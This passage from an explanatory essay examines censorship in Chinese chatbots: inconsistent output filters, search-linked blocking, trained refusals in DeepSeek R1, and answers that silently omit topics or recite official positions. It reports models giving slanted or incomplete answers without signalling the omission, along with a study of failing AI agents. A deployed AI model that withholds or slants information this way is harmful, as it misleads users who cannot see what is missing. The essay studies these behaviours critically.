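When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at the input in one run, it did so in the other four as well. Output blocks were far less consistent. Across the five services, Ablove and colleagues counted 349 cases in which the answer to a question was blocked at the output at least once, but only 29 in which this happened in all five runs.

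An input filter receives the same words each time someone repeats a question, so a fixed rule gives a fixed result. An output filter receives whatever the model has just written, which varies from one attempt to the next. If a sensitive detail appears in the answer with probability p, and the filter catches it every time, the chance of five blocks in five runs is

p × p × p × p × p = p⁵

If a sensitive detail appears in 80% of the answers to each question, only about a third of those questions would lose all five answers. If it appears in 50%, only 3% would. Questions that are hard to answer without the sensitive name should be the exception, and the question about China's leader was one.

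Nine of DeepSeek's 70 output-blocked questions lost their answers every time, accounting for 45 of the 143 blocks. The other 98 blocks were spread across 61 questions, which the researchers had asked 305 times in all. Someone who asked DeepSeek one of those 61 questions once would have had about a one in three chance of losing the answer. A second person could easily have asked the same question, read the whole reply and doubted the first person's account.

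Besides the wording of the answer, the variation could come from the output filter, which may be inconsistent or may react differently depending on where it divides the text. Testing this would require sending the filter the same answer many times, which a user of the app cannot do.

Input filters can also be inconsistent. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), an experiment on a guessing game, Moonshot's service rejected long prompts made of ordinary encyclopedia entries as "high risk". It rejected ten identical requests in a row, although two earlier requests with the same prompt had gone through. These prompts held hundreds of entries each and were sent through Moonshot's developer interface more than a year after the Michigan tests, so they are weak evidence of how Kimi treated a one-line question in 2025. They are still a reason not to treat five identical results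 as proof of a fixed rule.

### Whether searching leads to blocking

DeepSeek searched the web in about 15% of the runs that passed its input filter, whereas Qwen searched in 98%. DeepSeek answered 22.4% of the time when it completed a search, compared with 88.3% when it skipped the search.

Searching could plausibly cause the blocking, though this is not established. DeepSeek's searches returned 18 links on average, some to sites that the Great Firewall blocks in mainland China, such as Wikipedia and The New York Times. An answer based on foreign reporting may be more likely to contain names and events that trigger a filter. DeepSeek blocked 28 of 33 responses after searches that returned a Wikipedia link.

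But DeepSeek triggered searches automatically, probably more often for questions about politics and recent events, which were also the most likely to set off a filter. The same difference would then appear even if the search had no effect. Separating the two explanations would have required asking the same questions with search forced on and forced off.

The other services also make a general rule unlikely. Kimi, like DeepSeek, answered less often after a search (67% of the time) than without one (90.9%). Qwen answered more often after a search (94.7%) than without one (80%), but it skipped so few searches that the 80% figure comes from only about 20 runs. Qwen also retrieved Wikipedia links far more often than DeepSeek did and blocked only 9% of the responses that followed, so the same source could lead to a block on one service and an answer on another.

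Another problem is that DeepSeek's search percentages together imply more than 220 output blocks, far above the 143 that fit the paper's other totals. The exact figures are doubtful, but the gap between 22.4% and 88.3% is large enough that some difference probably remains.

### The same filters in other countries

The researchers ran the main tests from the United States, according to the slides by Ablove and colleagues. In late February 2025, they had also tested all five services from public Wi-Fi networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao applied their input blocks consistently in all three places. Baidu-Chat stopped 14 questions before the search stage in every location. The error messages and other signals in the traffic had the same form everywhere.

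On this evidence, DeepSeek was not unusual among chatbots in censoring users abroad, although Ron Deibert had called it unusual for doing so in January. One company might behave this way because it had not prepared for foreign users, but that explanation is weaker when five companies do it.

DeepSeek's app connected to the same two server addresses from all three countries. Those addresses belong to Cloudflare, an American company that relays traffic for other websites, so they do not show where the model or its filter was running. Ablove and colleagues do not report output blocks separately for each country. They also did not test from mainland China, where the filters may have been the same or stricter.

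## Censorship inside the model, and tests up to November 2026

The Michigan and Berkeley researchers left out refusals that the models wrote themselves. Only those refusals and any slant in the answers remain when someone runs an open-weight model at home, and both come from the model's training.

Training can introduce censorship into a model in two ways. Developers can deliberately teach the model to refuse certain questions or to answer them with official phrases. A model can also pick up a slant from its training text, since text that has been through Chinese censorship already lacks the forbidden views. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) call this second effect "censorship bias" in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*.

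### R1 without the app

Naseh and colleagues looked for questions that R1 censored and other companies' models did not. They took their subjects from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and that the news site China Digital Times had archived. They collected matching questions from Reddit and Twitter, had GPT-4o write others, and threw out any that one of three American models flagged as unsafe. This filtering was necessary because OpenAI's o3-mini-high had declined about 83% of an earlier collection's prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects, many of which asked for something harmful. They kept the remaining questions that R1 censored, about 10,030 in all.

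Only 2.7% of R1's responses to these questions were refusals. In the other 97.3%, R1 skipped its reasoning trace and produced a standard passage favourable to China. When asked about the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, it called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory" and gave no history of the movement. Other models did this much less on the same questions.

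| Model | Share of the 10,030 questions censored |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100%, by selection |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models distilled from R1 | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B | 0.13%, counting clear refusals only |

The table exaggerates the gap between R1 and V3, because its questions were selected based on R1's failures. A second set of 2,880 questions, 30 for each of 96 subjects, is a fairer test of R1. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects and more than 90% on 86. The lowest rate, two thirds, was for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign of 1958. These questions were also all about sensitive subjects, so the figures don't describe everyday use.

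A distilled version with eight billion parameters censored 0.25% of the questions. Fortune's Meyer had run a model of the same size on a laptop, so Meyer's results did not show how the full R1 would respond. QwQ-32B answered nearly everything when the researchers ran it themselves but was much stricter on Alibaba's website, though they give no figure for its answers there.

A small amount of training can produce this behaviour. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples for a small Qwen model. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and also began to censor other Chinese political subjects.

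These results seem to conflict with the January 2025 reports, in which R1 wrote at length about Tiananmen before the app deleted the text. This may be because R1's trained censorship depended on skipping the reasoning. Once R1 began to reason, it gave full answers to 97.86% of the questions it had previously censored. If DeepSeek's own service made the model reason first, the training would often have failed to prevent an answer, leaving the output filter to remove it.

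### Reasoning that ends as soon as it begins

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found the same missing reasoning in a distilled 70-billion-parameter version of R1. It compared this version with Meta's Llama 3.3, which DeepSeek had built it from, and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. All three refused similar requests about crime, but only the DeepSeek version also refused on subjects such as Taiwan, human rights, protests and censorship.

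Rager and colleagues examined 300 of its responses, balanced between refusals and other answers. The reasoning ended immediately in 96% of the refusals, but only 60% of the responses with no reasoning were refusals. If the set contained exactly 150 of each, about 144 refusals and 96 other answers lacked reasoning. The other answers without reasoning included short replies to harmless questions and longer answers that followed the Communist Party's positions.

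The missing reasoning was mostly a sign that the model would refuse, rather than the cause. When the researchers made the model skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three, one of them about types of tea. They caution that their method can't distinguish a refusal the developer intended from one the model learned by accident.

The study is hard to reconcile with *R1dacted*, which found censorship in only 0.15% of the 70-billion-parameter model's answers. The two studies used different questions, which may fully explain the discrepancy, but compression may also have contributed. The American search company Perplexity had retrained the same model to remove its political censorship. A compressed copy of the retrained model, with its parameters stored less precisely to save computing power, still refused questions on ten groups of politically sensitive subjects, while the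 full-precision version refused none on those subjects. Perplexity had been serving the compressed copy to customers, and fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

### Answers with something missing

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) compares R1's reasoning with its final answers. In February and March 2025, the researchers asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 subjects from the China Digital Times archive and on 20 unrelated ones, such as the Suez Canal blockage. They used DeepSeek's developer interface, so its filters may still have been active. Four requests returned the error "Content Exists Risk" and eight returned empty responses.

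For the rest, Qiu and colleagues counted how many of the words in each topic appeared in the reasoning and in the answer:

relevance = (topic words in the answer ÷ topic words in the reasoning) × 100

On 72 topics, about 11%, the score was zero, meaning the reasoning used at least one of the topic words and the answer used none. This happened most often with questions about the legal system, politics and history, and never with the 20 comparison topics. With only 20 comparison topics, though, there would be roughly a one in ten chance of finding no such case even if the true rate were 11%.

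The score is also crude. An answer that called a scandal "this incident" could get a zero, and so could a stock sentence inserted by a filter. But some answers plainly had nothing to do with the question, and overall, scores were significantly lower for sensitive topics than for the others.

A further test by Qiu and colleagues is less convincing. They gave R1's reasoning to V3 as a new prompt and treated V3's output as the answer R1 should have written. Words such as "objective", "suggestion" and "transparency" were often missing from R1's real answers, and they interpret this as suppression. But V3 may have been reviewing the reasoning as if it were someone's draft, which would explain words like "objective" and "suggestion".

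Unlike a retraction, an incomplete answer doesn't show the user that something is missing, so the user may not know to look elsewhere. RSF asked DeepSeek twice why Zhang Zhan, a journalist who had reported on the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, was in prison. The two answers were nearly identical. Both praised China's "independent judiciary" and neither mentioned Zhang by name. A reader who already knew the case would notice the omission, but the people most likely to ask are those who don't know the case.

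Of the three chatbots that RSF tested, DeepSeek refused to answer most often, and it did so clearly. Qwen had also blocked fewer questions than DeepSeek in the Michigan tests. In the RSF tests it gave longer answers, including one that dismissed reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs as "baseless speculation".

The slant can also appear in answers to questions that have nothing to do with China. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that models asked about human rights or opposition in another country sometimes recited China's official positions instead. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi did this in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter.

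American models have a milder form of the problem. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that a Nature study found Chinese state media had entered AI training data and could influence answers about China. *Model Audit* tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 828 political prompts. All nine were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. The comparison doesn't show which answers were more accurate, but someone who asks in only one language wouldn't see the difference.

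### Whether a deleted answer proves that the model knows

People often take a deleted answer as proof that the model knows the truth and the company is hiding it. For example, *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords*, a Gazzetta newsletter article about DeepSeek, says, "The knowledge is already inside the model."

A deletion proves only that the deployed system produced the text. That system includes the model, the company's instructions to it and any search tool. With web search on, the model may have taken the facts from a foreign news site seconds earlier. Without search, the same model might have had no information about the subject, especially if the event happened after its training.

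*R1dacted* is better evidence of what R1 had learned, because it didn't rely on DeepSeek's app or on search. The full answers that R1 gave after reasoning must have come from its own parameters, though they may have been wrong.

An answer that criticizes the Chinese government can still be false. Perplexity's retrained version of R1 described Qin Yongmin, a veteran dissident, as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy. According to GPT-4.1, which judged the answers for Naseh and colleagues, Qin was neither, though he did sign the manifesto. If DeepSeek's app had shown that answer and then deleted it, the deletion might have made the false claims more believable, even though a filter that reacts to the subject doesn't check whether an answer is true.

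### Forbidden words or forbidden meanings

In November 2025, Gazzetta asked DeepSeek hundreds of questions in Traditional Chinese about labour rights, and again saw answers disappear partway through. It concluded that the filter blocks certain meanings, whatever words express them. By its account, DeepSeek would discuss strikes but not independent unions, which last longer than strikes and can spread from one factory to another. The filter also allowed demands for higher pay but not demands to change the political system. DeepSeek would describe what an official complaints channel does, but deleted text that called the channel a cynical performance.

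A filter could work this way, since classifiers such as Qwen3Guard judge whole passages and aren't limited to a list of words. But Gazzetta's examples don't show whether text is blocked for its meaning or its wording. In one pair, the blocked text refers to "regime collapse" and says that the ruler is afraid, while the permitted text compares society to a slow-cooked soup. A simple list of forbidden phrases would block the first and allow the second. The two texts also differ slightly in meaning, because a society can boil over like soup without its government falling.

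Gazzetta also doesn't report how often it repeated each test. In the Michigan tests, DeepSeek often blocked one answer to a question and let the next through, so the results for a single pair could differ by chance. A stronger test would use the same sensitive words in texts with opposite meanings and repeat each text many times. Gazzetta acknowledges that it inferred the existence of a separate filter, because it couldn't see inside the system. It also inferred what the filter reacts to.

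Some evidence suggests that names can trigger deletion. When RSF asked DeepSeek to list Chinese Nobel laureates, the names of several scientists appeared, but the whole text vanished when it reached "Liu", the surname of Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the 2010 Peace Prize. The list contained no argument about the government. Liu is one of the most common surnames in China, so the filter had probably received more of the text than the screen had shown. DeepSeek may well use both a word list and a classifier, since the government's 2024 requirements cover both.

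### An unexplained error in February 2026

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as web search and email. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers looked for ways such agents fail. One agent, Quinn, used Kimi K2.5, a model that ran on the servers of its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI.

A researcher asked Quinn about Jimmy Lai, the Hong Kong media owner whom a court had just sentenced to 20 years in prison. Quinn gathered information and began a summary that listed the charges, the forced closure of Lai's newspaper and the foreign condemnation of the sentence. The text stopped in the middle of a line, with the message "An unknown error occurred".

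*Agents of Chaos* attributes the cut-off reply to Moonshot's service. This would match the Michigan tests, in which Kimi broke off answers and sent an error. But the message gave no reason, and a technical fault could also have produced it. The published log shows only one attempt at the Lai question and no comparison on another company's servers.

The same agent had also failed twice when a researcher asked about Rager's work on censorship in DeepSeek. One of those replies is stronger evidence of a filter, because it suddenly switched to a Chinese sentence saying it could not answer for now and suggesting another topic. But both replies broke off where the model was writing out a marker that separates reasoning from the final answer, and software can mistake such a marker for a real instruction. Such a fault might explain the errors, but would less easily explain the Chinese refusal.

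### DeepSeek in November 2026

On the night of November 17, 2026, researchers asked nine models, four of them Chinese, six questions about feminism in China, in Spanish and Chinese. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) reports that text twice appeared and then vanished.

In one case, the researchers asked DeepSeek in Spanish whether Weibo, a Chinese social network, and similar platforms delete feminist posts or accounts. DeepSeek displayed its reasoning as it found 29 search results, opened five pages and began summarizing them, noting that China's internet regulator had targeted the promotion of "extreme feminism" in its clean-up campaigns. The researchers saved the screen a few seconds after asking. When they looked again, the app had replaced the text with an apology that the subject was beyond its "current scope".

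Fortune had recorded almost the same sentence 22 months earlier. Ron Deibert of the Citizen Lab had expected DeepSeek to change how it treated foreign users as public discussion grew, but in this respect it had not.

The deleted text is poor evidence of what DeepSeek's model had learned in training, because the model was summarizing pages it had just opened. But the information about the regulator was correct. AIthropology Lab traced it to a campaign the regulator had launched in January 2025, so the app had deleted a fact that the Chinese government had made public.

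A single night's test can show that the behaviour still exists but not how common it is. If each model answered every question once in each language, there were 108 answers, and two deletions are too few for a reliable rate. One attempt is also likely to miss an intermittent filter. If a service deletes its answer to a question one time in three, a single try has a 33% chance of catching it, while five tries have a chance of

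1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 87%

The researchers found the DeepSeek deletion by saving the screen and looking again later. Unless they recorded every session in full, they could have missed text that appeared and was deleted in between.
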